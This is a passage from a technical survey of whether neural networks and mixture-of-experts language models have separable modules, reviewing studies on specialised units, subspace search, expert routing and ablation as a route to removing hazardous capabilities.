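$$\left(\min_i \left[w_1 s_1^{(i)} + w_2 s_2^{(i)}\right]\right)^2 + 2 w_1 w_2 \langle s_1 s_2 \rangle > \left(w_1 \min_i s_1^{(i)}\right)^2 + \left(w_2 \min_i s_2^{(i)}\right)^2$$

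for every pair of nonzero weights. Here $i$ runs over the examples in the data, and $\langle s_1 s_2 \rangle$ is the average product of the variables. Weights of opposite sign bring in the cases where one variable is high and the other low, so what matters is whether the data reach far enough into all four corners of the rectangle that the two ranges define. If every corner is occupied, the units specialise, even when the variables are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing one data point switched the best network from specialised to mixed units.

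That sensitivity comes partly from the demand for perfect encoding. When the researchers allowed some error, the best network ignored extremely rare points. The theorem covers only linear networks, but the pattern held when the team trained nonlinear ones. In one experiment, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When all 81 combinations occurred, separate units encoded region and position. Removing combinations at the corners of this nine-by-nine grid made the units increasingly mixed, but removing the diagonal did not. Without the limits on energy and sign, the units did not specialise even when region and position were independent.

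The theory also explains two seemingly contradictory experiments on grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that encode an animal's position. In one experiment the cells encoded only position even when rewards were present, while in the other their code warped towards the rewards. Dorrell and colleagues point out that the first experiment included periods with randomly placed rewards, so every combination of position and reward was possible. The second kept the possible reward sites fixed for the day, which ruled out many combinations. When they trained networks on a blend of the two conditions, the units stayed specialised until every room had fixed rewards.

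The same pressures probably don't shape a language model. ReLU and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, resemble the two constraints, but a transformer's hidden state can take negative values, so the theory gives no reason to expect specialised units in it.

Mixing of this kind also need not prevent deletion. The network encodes every variable perfectly and a linear readout recovers each one, so some linear change of coordinates always separates them. But when a chance collision puts two features entirely on one shared unit, as in $f_1 - f_2$, no linear change of coordinates can separate them, however many spare units the layer has.

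### Mixing that comes from an unmeasured variable

A unit that encodes only one variable can also look mixed if the analysis leaves that variable out. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track the positions of three objects as it moved through simulated rooms. The objects lay in a line in half the rooms, so their positions were correlated, but every combination of positions could occur. As predicted, each unit encoded one object. When the researchers analysed the network as if they knew of only two objects, the units for the third appeared to respond to both of the others.

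Suppose three variables $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ have equal variance, and $s_3$ has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the other two, which are uncorrelated with each other. If a unit's activity equals $s_3$, a regression on $s_1$ and $s_2$ alone gives both a coefficient of 0.5, as linear mixing would. Adding $s_3$ to the regression changes the coefficients to 0 for $s_1$ and $s_2$ and 1 for $s_3$.

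This probably affects some recordings that neuroscientists have classified as mixed, though Dorrell and colleagues accept that many neurons really are mixed. In language models, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) similarly found that units which seem to mix concepts often respond to a word form that the concepts share. For example, a unit active for both influenza and malicious software may simply respond to the word "virus", in which case deleting the unit would not specifically remove either capability. An auditor can check for this by comparing texts that use the word in each sense with texts on the same topics that don't use it.

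### Separate directions in mixed units

Even truly mixed units can carry functions that are easy to separate, as the 45-degree rotation showed. To put numbers on it, suppose a layer has two units, and two functions with strengths $a$ and $b$ lie along the directions

$$u = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1), \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, -1).$$

The first unit's activity is $(a+b)/\sqrt 2$ and the second's is $(a-b)/\sqrt 2$, so both units respond to both functions. Later layers recover $a$ by projecting the activity onto $u$, and $b$ by projecting it onto $v$. If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, deleting the first unit changes the recovered values to 1 and −1, which are both wrong. Projecting out $u$ (subtracting the activity's component along $u$) changes them to 0 and 1 instead, which removes the first function and leaves the second intact.

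This works because $u$ and $v$ are at right angles. If the angle between two unit directions has cosine $c$, then by Pythagoras, projecting out the first direction leaves $1 - c^2$ of the second function's squared strength, or 64% at $c = 0.6$.

A more careful deletion avoids this loss. If $u$ is $(1, 0)$ and $v$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the layer's activity is $(a + 0.6b,\ 0.8b)$. Projecting out $u$ leaves $(0,\ 0.8b)$, and a later layer that reads along $v$ gets $0.64b$. If we instead solve for $a$ and $b$, set $a$ to zero and rebuild the activity, we get $(0.6b,\ 0.8b)$, and the reading along $v$ is $b$. This method changes to slanted coordinates, deletes one of them and changes back.

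When the directions of slanted coordinates nearly coincide, solving for $a$ and $b$ magnifies small errors. The condition number measures this risk. It is the ratio between the most and the least that a transformation stretches any direction. For two unit directions it equals $\sqrt{(1+c)/(1-c)}$, which is 2 at $c = 0.6$ and about 14 at $c = 0.99$.

When a layer holds more features than dimensions, no choice of linear coordinates can give each feature its own axis. The toy models sometimes arranged five features as a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Projecting out one feature's direction in that arrangement also removes about 10% of the squared strength of each neighbouring feature and 65% of the squared strength of each of the other two.

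Deleting a single direction can do less damage to other features in a large layer than in a small one. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of $d(d-m)/m$ on the total squared overlap between $d$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions. For 2,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average is only 0.05% per pair if the directions are spread as evenly as possible. However, a capability is unlikely to occupy a single direction. Deleting a subspace of 100 dimensions from such a layer would remove about 10% of the squared strength of a typical unrelated feature. Experiments are needed to determine whether real capabilities lie in subspaces small and separate enough to delete.

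### Networks trained on many tasks

The most detailed evidence comes from recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained each network on 20 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to monkeys, such as reporting the stronger of two stimuli or responding in the opposite direction to a cue. The units formed clusters, each active in certain tasks.

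Their measure of specialisation for two tasks A and B compares how much a unit's activity varies across the trials of each:

$$\mathrm{FTV} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_A - \mathrm{Var}_B}{\mathrm{Var}_A + \mathrm{Var}_B}.$$

This fractional task variance is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B and 0 for one that varies equally in both.

Clusters appeared only with some activation functions, the nonlinear functions that turn a unit's input into its activity. Networks using softplus, $\ln(1 + e^x)$, which is always positive, formed clear clusters, while networks using tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, did not. Yang and colleagues concluded that it might be better to study the tanh networks' activity as a whole than to sort their units into clusters.

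In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) asked what the clusters do. They trained networks on 15 tasks and traced the states the activity settles into. Tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring of stable states, one for each possible direction. Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable pattern of activity a dynamical motif. When they silenced one cluster, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response, because the network could no longer turn the remembered direction into an output. Silencing another cluster affected the tasks that required a response opposite to the cue.

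The clusters are therefore modules for steps that several tasks share, much like the prefrontal clusters that Rediff reported. Deleting the memory ring would damage every task that requires remembering a direction. Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared their motifs, so the sharing did not result from the networks' small size. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar division in networks trained on five choice tasks. Every network had a cluster of neurons active in all the tasks and other clusters specialised for one or two of them.

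Shared motifs also support Deeb and Roger's objection that fast relearning is not necessarily evidence of hidden knowledge. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on every task except one, in which it had to remember a cue and later respond in the opposite direction. They then froze the network and trained only the weights of a new input that indicated the missing task, one weight per unit. The network learned the task quickly. Training beforehand on just two tasks that contained the necessary motifs worked about as well, but learning was slower and less reliable when the earlier tasks lacked the "opposite" motif. A language model could likewise quickly learn a skill that had been filtered out of its training data, if its remaining skills are enough to assemble the missing one.

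Driscoll and colleagues also found similar clusters in tanh networks, but in directions that do not align with single units. They suggest, much as Dorrell and colleagues do, that motifs that could interfere with each other need separate subspaces, and that when activity is penalised and cannot be negative, the separate subspaces that require the least activity align with single units. Tanh units can have negative activity, so the subspaces need not align with them. Johnston and Fusi, in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, report modular representations in another set of trained networks, although Fusi has argued for mixed selectivity in the brain.

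### Searching for separable subspaces

In October 2026 researchers tested directly whether tanh networks can lose one task and keep another. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for a matrix $Q$ that turns a layer's activity $h$ into new coordinates and sorts these into three blocks:

$$Qh = [z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\mathrm{res}}].$$

The blocks $z_A$ and $z_B$ should each serve one function, and the residual $z_{\mathrm{res}}$ holds everything else. The researchers search at three levels, each more permissive than the last. A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of units. An orthogonal matrix may also rotate the activity, as the example with $u$ and $v$ required. An invertible matrix may also use slanted coordinates, but its condition number is limited.

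For the recurrent networks, the search trains $Q$ together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_A(z_A),\, y^A\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(f_B(z_B),\, y^B\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}},$$

where $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the correct outputs for the two tasks, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, and the last term enforces the chosen level. The objective rewards blocks that contain enough information to perform a task. It does not require that the network depend on them, and for this the researchers turn to ablation. At every time step they set one block to zero, convert the remaining coordinates back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue.

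A double dissociation index summarises the result. It is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if that difference is negative. The index is strict because a selective ablation cannot make up for an unselective one.

The main test used two tasks from Yang and colleagues that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a cue, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Networks with 256 units learned 11 tasks in all, each with accuracy above 95%.

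| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of units, ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, ablating units chosen by their task variance did at least as much unintended damage as intended damage, and a trained search over permutations raised the score only to 0.08. Rotation recovered a clear dissociation in the same network. Even a perfect separation would be expected to score only about 0.8, because a response counts as correct within 36 degrees of the target and random answers would therefore be right 20% of the time.

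The invertible level scored slightly lower than the orthogonal one in the softplus network. Every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so the best invertible matrix must score at least as high as the best orthogonal one, and the search evidently missed it. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a separation that the search failed to find.

Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks on a task in which moving, coloured stimuli appear with a signal that tells the network whether to judge the motion or the colour. Here neither sets of units nor rotations separated the two judgements, but slanted coordinates did. Average accuracies after each ablation at the invertible level were:

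| Ablated block | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so these averages give an index of $0.314 - 0.036 = 0.278$. Guessing scores 50%, so without the motion block the network lost nearly all of its ability to judge motion. Both judgements also depended on the residual, so a network can evidently contain a separable part for each of two functions and still need a shared part for both.

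A simpler method, linear regression, failed on the same networks. It found one direction that predicted the motion and another, almost at right angles to the first, that predicted the colour. Each accounted for roughly three quarters of the variance, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks did not depend on the information in those directions, so this is another case in which decoding is a poor guide to where a capability is.

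### Whether the search creates what it finds

Controls make it unlikely that the dissociations arose only because the search was flexible enough to separate anything. This was a concern because the procedure is optimised to make each block sufficient for its own function, and the researchers keep the version that does best on a proxy for the index. In the motion and colour networks, the trained matrices averaged an index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random matrices with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for matrices trained on shuffled answers. The researchers also ran the ablations on fresh trials.

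The search also failed, as it should have, when both tasks in a pair relied on the same comparison. Saha and colleagues paired the task of reporting the stronger of two stimuli with a variant that adds a delay between them, and with another in which the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. Even with the best settings for each pair, no index exceeded 0.06 in either type of network. These networks are entangled yet small enough to study completely, and the shared motifs that Driscoll and colleagues found suggest why the entanglement happens.

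These failures may be more relevant than the successes to removing hazardous capabilities. Separating virology from contract law would resemble separating the pair of tasks with nothing in common, but separating virus enhancement from vaccine design might well resemble separating the pairs that share their core computation. A better choice of coordinates helps separate distinct functions that are spread across the same units, but not functions that are largely the same.

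### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues extended the search to pretrained models. No simple list of correct outputs defines a function in these models, so they used contrastive training, which pulls chosen pairs of inputs together in one block and pushes other inputs away. For language, one block learned from pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, and the other from pairs with the same grammatical structure but different content. The models were small by current standards, from 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

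The researchers tested retrieval by finding a given sentence's nearest neighbours in each block and counting how often these matched it in grammar or in meaning. To score grammar, they subtracted the meaning block's accuracy at finding sentences with matching grammar from the syntax block's accuracy, then divided the difference by the syntax block's accuracy. A score of 1 means that the meaning block never finds such sentences, and 0 means that the two blocks are equally good at finding them. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the models, this score for the nearest neighbour was 0.00 with permutations, 0.85 with rotations and 0.95 with invertible matrices. The corresponding scores for meaning were 0.00, 0.48 and 0.79.

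Vision models gave a similar ordering when the researchers separated an image's content from its artistic style, except in the ResNet family, where style remained hard to isolate. Shuffling the content and style labels again brought the scores close to chance.

These results show that different directions carry different information, which is weaker evidence than that from the recurrent networks. Nobody deleted the syntax block from a language model and checked whether the model still understood sentences but made grammatical mistakes. Such a test matters because, in the motion and colour experiment, directions that carried the information turned out to be dispensable. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as the natural next step.

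The separation was also incomplete. In the vision model Swin-Base, the style block was about 69% as accurate as the content block at retrieving the single best match for content, even with an invertible matrix. Deleting the content block would therefore leave a good deal of information about content behind. This degree of specialisation is still useful to a scientist studying how a network is organised, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to remove a capability. Saha and colleagues did not run a relearning test, in which the remaining information would probably help the model recover the capability.

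The method also requires naming both functions in advance and supplying examples of each, and it separates only two at a time. A developer removing virology from a language model would have to preserve hundreds of other skills, including some that nobody has thought to test. The subspace that separates virology from contract law may not be the one that separates it from medicine, so the developer would need a single subspace whose removal harms none of these skills.

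## What experts in language models respond to, and what breaks without them

A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into experts, so a developer might hope to remove a capability by deleting the experts that hold it, without searching for subspaces. The easiest way to look for these experts is to keep a routing record, which logs the experts the router chose for each token. Researchers have analysed such records since at least 2021 and drawn conflicting conclusions from them. More recently, some have switched experts off and measured what the model could no longer do.

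### Words, syntax and topics

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) looked for experts that specialise in subjects such as biology or philosophy in Mixtral, an early open model with eight experts per layer, and found no obvious pattern. The router spread scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers over the experts in about the same proportions, and only a collection of synthetic maths problems differed slightly. Syntax seemed to matter more. For example, the router always sent the indentation in computer code to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

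*OpenMoE* (2024) describes an even simpler rule in another family of models, which sent a token to the same expert whatever its context. These assignments formed very early in training and persisted even when the developers cut the share of code in the training data from about 52% to 20%. The first several layers of DeepSeek-V4 are designed to give each token a fixed expert in the same way.

It is hard to tell from a routing record whether an expert responds to words or to topics, because topics differ in their vocabulary. *OLMoE* (2024), which introduced an open model with 64 experts per layer, describes an expert that responded to family terms and was also among the most active on books, where such terms are common. Someone who looked only at document type might have called it a literature expert.

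Putting the same word in different contexts helps separate the effect of the word from the effect of its context. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) placed "apple" in everyday text and in computer code, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The experts chosen in the two contexts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones, so context affected the choice. They suspect that the OpenMoE models ignored context because they had not been trained for long enough.

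Their explanation of routing starts from the router's arithmetic. The score of expert $i$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's hidden state $x$, which we can write as $p_i \cdot x$. For two tokens with states $x$ and $x'$,

$$|p_i \cdot x - p_i \cdot x'| \le \|p_i\|\,\|x - x'\|,$$

so tokens with similar states get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. The converse does not hold. Suppose one direction in the hidden state carries "viral proteins", another at right angles to it carries "tax law", and $p_i$ has a weight of 1 on each. Text about either subject then gives expert $i$ a score of 1. The expert has mixed selectivity even though the model keeps the two subjects perfectly separate in the hidden state.

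Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that a record of which experts are active can depend on when it is taken. In deeper layers, texts from unrelated domains could activate nearly the same experts while the model was processing its prompt. Other experts were almost inactive at that stage but still mattered once the model began generating text.

### Language experts and task experts

Ranking experts by how often the router uses them mostly identifies general-purpose ones. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied three models and found a small group of experts that received most of the routing in every subject tested. Experts outside this group apparently handle subject knowledge. A search for specialists therefore has to subtract each expert's usual rate of use from its rate on the subject in question.

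Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, scored each expert by the share of tokens that activate it in a given kind of text, minus the share that activate it in general English text. An expert active on 45% of maths tokens and 10% of general tokens scores 0.35 for maths. They applied this measure to four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers of 128 experts. At thresholds of 0.3 or higher, no expert in any of the models counted as a specialist both in languages other than English and in maths or medicine.

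Language experts and task experts also tended to matter in different layers. For languages a model knew well, routing differed from routing for English mainly in the first and last layers, while in the middle layers a sentence and its translation activated similar experts. Suppressing language experts in the early and late layers, or task experts in the middle layers, caused a large drop in performance. Suppressing either kind in the other layers did little harm.

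This is good evidence of some division of labour between languages and tasks, but the lack of overlap is less striking than it sounds because the threshold selects only experts with extreme preferences. Two small sets can easily have no experts in common even if most of the other experts serve both functions. Experts with a strong preference can also process other text, and the maths expert in the example above still processes a tenth of general text.

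Bandarkar and colleagues then boosted task experts instead of suppressing them. They used English text to identify 22 maths experts in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and raised these experts' router scores while the model solved maths problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0%, so these experts evidently help with maths in several languages.

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, made a still smaller change, tripling the router's weight for a single expert in each of ten models. Scores on a sample of maths questions rose in all ten. The researchers conclude that domain-specific experts exist, but the result shows only that giving an expert more weight helps, not that the model depends on that expert.

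### Narrow tasks or unrelated collections

A third view is that experts specialise in tasks much narrower than a subject. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, collected the 20 passages where each expert contributed most to the hidden state and asked a language model to describe what the expert does. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another responds to patents and legal documents, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

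To check the descriptions, another language model had to decide which of 20 further passages fitted each one. In half of the passages the expert was active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of true cases found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences to test 30 of the descriptions. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert that completes idioms should be active at "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. In 80% of cases, the router did not choose the expert for sentences written for other experts. They describe this as causal evidence, but they calculated each expert's direct contribution to the output without removing any expert,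 so other experts might have compensated if one had been removed.

Their other main finding is that a single unit inside an expert is often enough to recognise a concept, while a single unit is enough much less often in dense models, which have no experts. They tested 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and programming languages, using the activity of a few units in each of 12 models. However, the test used only tokens that the router had already sent to the expert, and the researchers kept the best expert for each concept. A high score therefore shows that the model has a good unit for the concept, but that unit may also respond to other things.

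*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that the descriptions capture only part of what an expert does. Herbst and colleagues drew their passages from those on which an expert was most active, which favours its dominant role. They also used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, which makes high scores easier to get. With that split, answering "yes" every time gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. When only 15% of the passages are positive, which is closer to real use, the same strategy scores 0.26. On a test with this lower rate and stricter judging, descriptions made with Herbst and colleagues' method averaged 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE.

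Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert specialises in a collection of unrelated features. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, then sorted the features from all the experts into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one group if it had a single subject, and into about 16.6 groups if the features were random. The averages were 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert, for example, responded to both medical conditions and electronic components.

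Lasy and colleagues suggest that training produces such combinations because subjects that seldom occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as rare features can share a unit in the toy models of superposition. Training also usually penalises uneven use of the experts. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, this penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts.

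The averages are well below the random value, so experts have some thematic coherence. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert. If several experts share a subject, this rule divides the subject's features among them and may make each expert look more varied than it is. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who would delete an expert because of its description, since an accurate label such as "Spanish" may cover only a small part of what the expert does.

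In November 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, traced specialisation to the units inside these mixed experts. They scored unit $i$ of expert $e$ by the size of its contributions to the layer's output over all tokens $t$ in a set of texts:

$$I_i^e = \sqrt{\sum_t \left[p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t)\right]^2}\; \|w_i^e\|,$$

where $p^e(t)$ is the router's weight for the expert, $a_i^e(t)$ is the unit's activity and $w_i^e$ holds the unit's output weights. They then took the top 6.25% of units in each layer for each domain, such as maths, medicine or code. Across six models, two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of these units, while different domains shared 15–24%. Random choice would give about 6%.

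On average, 28–40% of a domain's top units were not among the top units for any other domain. Most of these exclusive units were in just 13–23% of the experts, depending on the model, and the router used those experts more for that domain than for others. This explains how earlier researchers could find preferences for a domain without finding experts devoted to one. It also means deleting an expert rich in medical units would delete units that serve other domains.

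Zhou and colleagues also found that the top units depend on the form of the task. Multiple-choice questions and free-form answers on the same content shared about 35% of their top units, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same form. An auditor who used the WMDP questions to locate hazardous knowledge might therefore find many units that help with multiple-choice questions and miss some that the model needs to write out a protocol.

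### Whether routing predicts the effect of ablation

Developers who shrink a model often delete the experts with the lowest scores on some routing statistic, assuming that these experts matter least. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this assumption in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Their four statistics were how often the router uses an expert, the average size of its activity, how much that activity varies, and its average router weight when active. They tested each statistic in five layers of each model, for 60 combinations in total.

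For every combination they took 200 positions in ordinary text. At each position they set the output of the highest-ranked active expert to zero, measured the rise in the model's prediction error, and then did the same with the lowest-ranked active expert. If the statistic is a good predictor, the rise should usually be larger for the highest-ranked expert. They summarised the differences with Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by its standard deviation.

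No statistic reliably predicted which expert mattered more. All 60 values of $d$ were below 0.23, and their signs varied from layer to layer. Because there were 20 tests per model, Engmann and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0025 on a t-test and confirmation by a second test that is less sensitive to extreme values. The closest case was the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, where $d$ was 0.22. It passed the t-test but not the second test.

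To show that their method could detect a real effect, they also ranked the experts by the router's weight for the particular token. This control worked in OLMoE's last layer, with a $d$ of 0.23 and a p-value of 0.0013. But the second test gave a p-value of 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01 for this comparison, so the control would have failed the rule used to reject the closest statistic. The control's effect is also almost the same size as that statistic's. With 200 positions, $d$ is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction. The results therefore exclude a strong relationship between these statistics and an expert's importance, but not a weak one.

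The experiment also used general text and compared experts active on the same token. It did not test whether experts the router prefers for virology matter more for virology.

Engmann and colleagues suggest that many experts are redundant, so the choice of statistic hardly matters. In OLMoE, where eight experts process each token, they removed up to seven of the eight at one layer, starting with the highest-weighted. The table gives the rise in prediction error, in nats, for three of the six layers they tested. A rise of $r$ nats divides the probability of the correct next token by $e^r$.

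| Layer | One removed | Two removed | Seven removed | Seven removed, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.433 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.083 | 0.709 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.431 | 2.633 |

In layer 9, removing seven of the eight active experts lowered the probability of the correct token by an average of only about 8%. The last layer was more sensitive, but even there the median rise was below 0.02.

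The averages hide some large failures. At one position in twenty, the loss of seven experts in layer 9 at least halved the probability of the correct token, and the same loss in the last layer cut that probability by a factor of about 14 or more. A capability that appears rarely in ordinary text could be concentrated at such positions, in which case losing it would barely change an average over general text.

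It is also unclear what makes up for the missing experts. The eighth expert may do the same work as the other seven, but the hidden state also carries information past the layer, and later layers may compensate for the loss. The researchers removed experts from only one layer at a time, and the model might tolerate much less damage if they removed experts from many layers at once.

How redundant experts are depends on training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes small models trained on their data either once or 32 times. Repetition increased the damage from removing one expert by a factor of 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by a factor of 2.3 in models with 128 smaller ones. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, reduced the damage. Two models with the same architecture may therefore respond differently to the same deletion.

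A language model can depend heavily on a few of its experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its average score on nine tests from 70.2% to 55.0%. Deleting random experts had almost no effect. The three experts produce extreme values in the hidden state, and the attention mechanism relies on these values throughout the model.

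These experts look specialised if someone runs too few tests. Removing them cut accuracy on school maths problems from 89.6% to 42.4%, but accuracy on easy science questions only from 79.5% to 76.1%. An auditor who ran only these two tests could mistake the experts for maths specialists, although they support the model's general operation. The mistake resembles Jonas and Kording's "*Donkey Kong* transistors", with the added problem that maths is probably more sensitive to general damage than the science questions are.

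### Six families of experts in Command A+

Removing a group of experts can reveal a capability that survives the loss of any one of them. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, June 2026) reports such a test on Command A+, an open-weight model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active at a time. Each layer has one shared expert and 128 routed experts, and the router picks eight of the routed experts for each token. Cohere did not train the model specifically to have separable parts, as some developers do, so any modules would have had to emerge on their own.

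Salomone and colleagues used routing records to assemble six families of 16 experts, one each for Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, maths, code and general reasoning. Each family contained the routed experts that the model used most disproportionately for that material. The researchers fixed the families and their expected roles before removing anything. This guards against trying many ablations and reporting only the cleanest, a risk that Plaut's lesions illustrated.

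They then excluded one family at a time before the router made its selection, so that other experts could take its place. A family counted as a module if it met two conditions. The damage to its own material had to exceed the damage from random sets of 16 experts (the average of about ten such sets plus two standard deviations). And the worst damage to any other material had to be at most one third of the damage to its own. The main results, again as rises in prediction error in nats, were:

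| Family | Damage to its own material | Random sets | Worst damage elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | 0.35 |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – |

The ratio is the fourth column divided by the second, for example 0.43/1.80 = 0.24 for Arabic. Five of the six families mattered more for their own material than random experts did, so routing records carry some causal information about groups of experts. Selectivity was less common. Chinese clearly fails, at 0.37/0.63 = 0.59, and code just misses the limit, at 0.17/0.49 = 0.35. Spanish passes by only 0.002 nats.

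Arabic, Spanish and maths meet both conditions, but only Arabic passes a stricter version that allows for uncertainty. This version divides the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for damage to the family's own material by three. The result must exceed the upper end of the interval for the worst damage elsewhere. For Arabic, the result is 1.73/3 = 0.58, which is above 0.43. For Spanish, it is 1.23/3 = 0.41, which is already below the estimate of 0.43. For maths, it is 0.33/3 = 0.11, which is above the estimate of 0.08 but not above the upper end of its interval.

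Maths has a slightly better ratio than Arabic, but it fails because its effects are small compared with the uncertainty. The family may still be selective.

Salomone and colleagues found stronger signs of entanglement when they measured not only the error on a problem's text but also the error on its correct solution and the share of problems that the model solved. Without the maths family, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on maths problems and by 11 on a general test, a ratio of about 0.7. They suggest that the two skills share reasoning that a model needs for solving problems but not for predicting a short answer. However, the samples were tiny, and these drops amount to four of 25 maths problems and about nine of 80 general ones.

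Removing the code family raised the error on the text of programming problems by 1.29 nats and on that of maths problems by 0.62, but accuracy on 60 programming problems did not change. The experts clearly process code, but the model may not need them to write it. The result for Spanish depended on the choice of text. The family looked selective on one collection of passages, but on Wikipedia articles its removal also damaged Arabic. When the researchers repeated the test on a version of the model with more precise weights, Spanish also fell just short of the limit, while Arabic again passed.

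Even the Arabic family is a doubtful template for removing a capability. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens) from 8.2 to 49, but the 0.43-nat rise in English loss means that English perplexity also rose by about 54%. The removal still counts as selective under the one-third rule, but few developers would accept that side effect. The ratios also compare languages only with other languages, and skills only with other skills, so they do not show how removing the Arabic family affects maths or code.

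Salomone and colleagues may have chosen experts too crudely to find cleaner modules. Each family appears to consist of 16 expert numbers, masked in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next, so a family chosen separately in each layer might be more selective. The researchers also did not test any hazardous subject or retrain the model to see whether its ability in Arabic would return.

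Masking up to 32 of the experts that Command A+ used most widely across different kinds of text lowered its accuracy on the general test by only about 11 points. Together with the three critical experts that Su and colleagues found in Qwen3-30B-A3B, this result suggests that frequent use is a poor sign of importance.

### Languages, skills and differences between models

Salomone and colleagues suggest that languages separate more easily than skills because a language has its own script and vocabulary, which a router can readily distinguish, while maths, code and general reasoning share computations. Bandarkar and colleagues' findings support this. They found a division between language and task experts, and their language experts generally had stronger preferences than their maths and medicine experts.

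The results from Command A+ only partly fit the explanation. Chinese also has its own script, and it had the worst ratio of the five that could be calculated. Spanish shares most of its letters with English, yet the worst side effect of removing the Spanish family was on Arabic. This might be because the Spanish and Arabic families shared two experts, but the researchers did not remove those two separately.

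The amount of training text may also matter. Chen, Cai and colleagues found in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) that languages with plenty of training text rely on shared experts, while those with little depend more on their own experts. Chinese may have been common enough in Command A+'s training data to share experts with English, though nobody has tested this.

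Models also seem to differ in how much their routers separate languages from tasks. As a check on their method, Salomone and colleagues compared the top experts for different kinds of text in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They measured overlap as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.60 between two languages and 0.19 between a language and a task. In Command A+ the averages were 0.49 and 0.40, so its router hardly distinguished languages from tasks.

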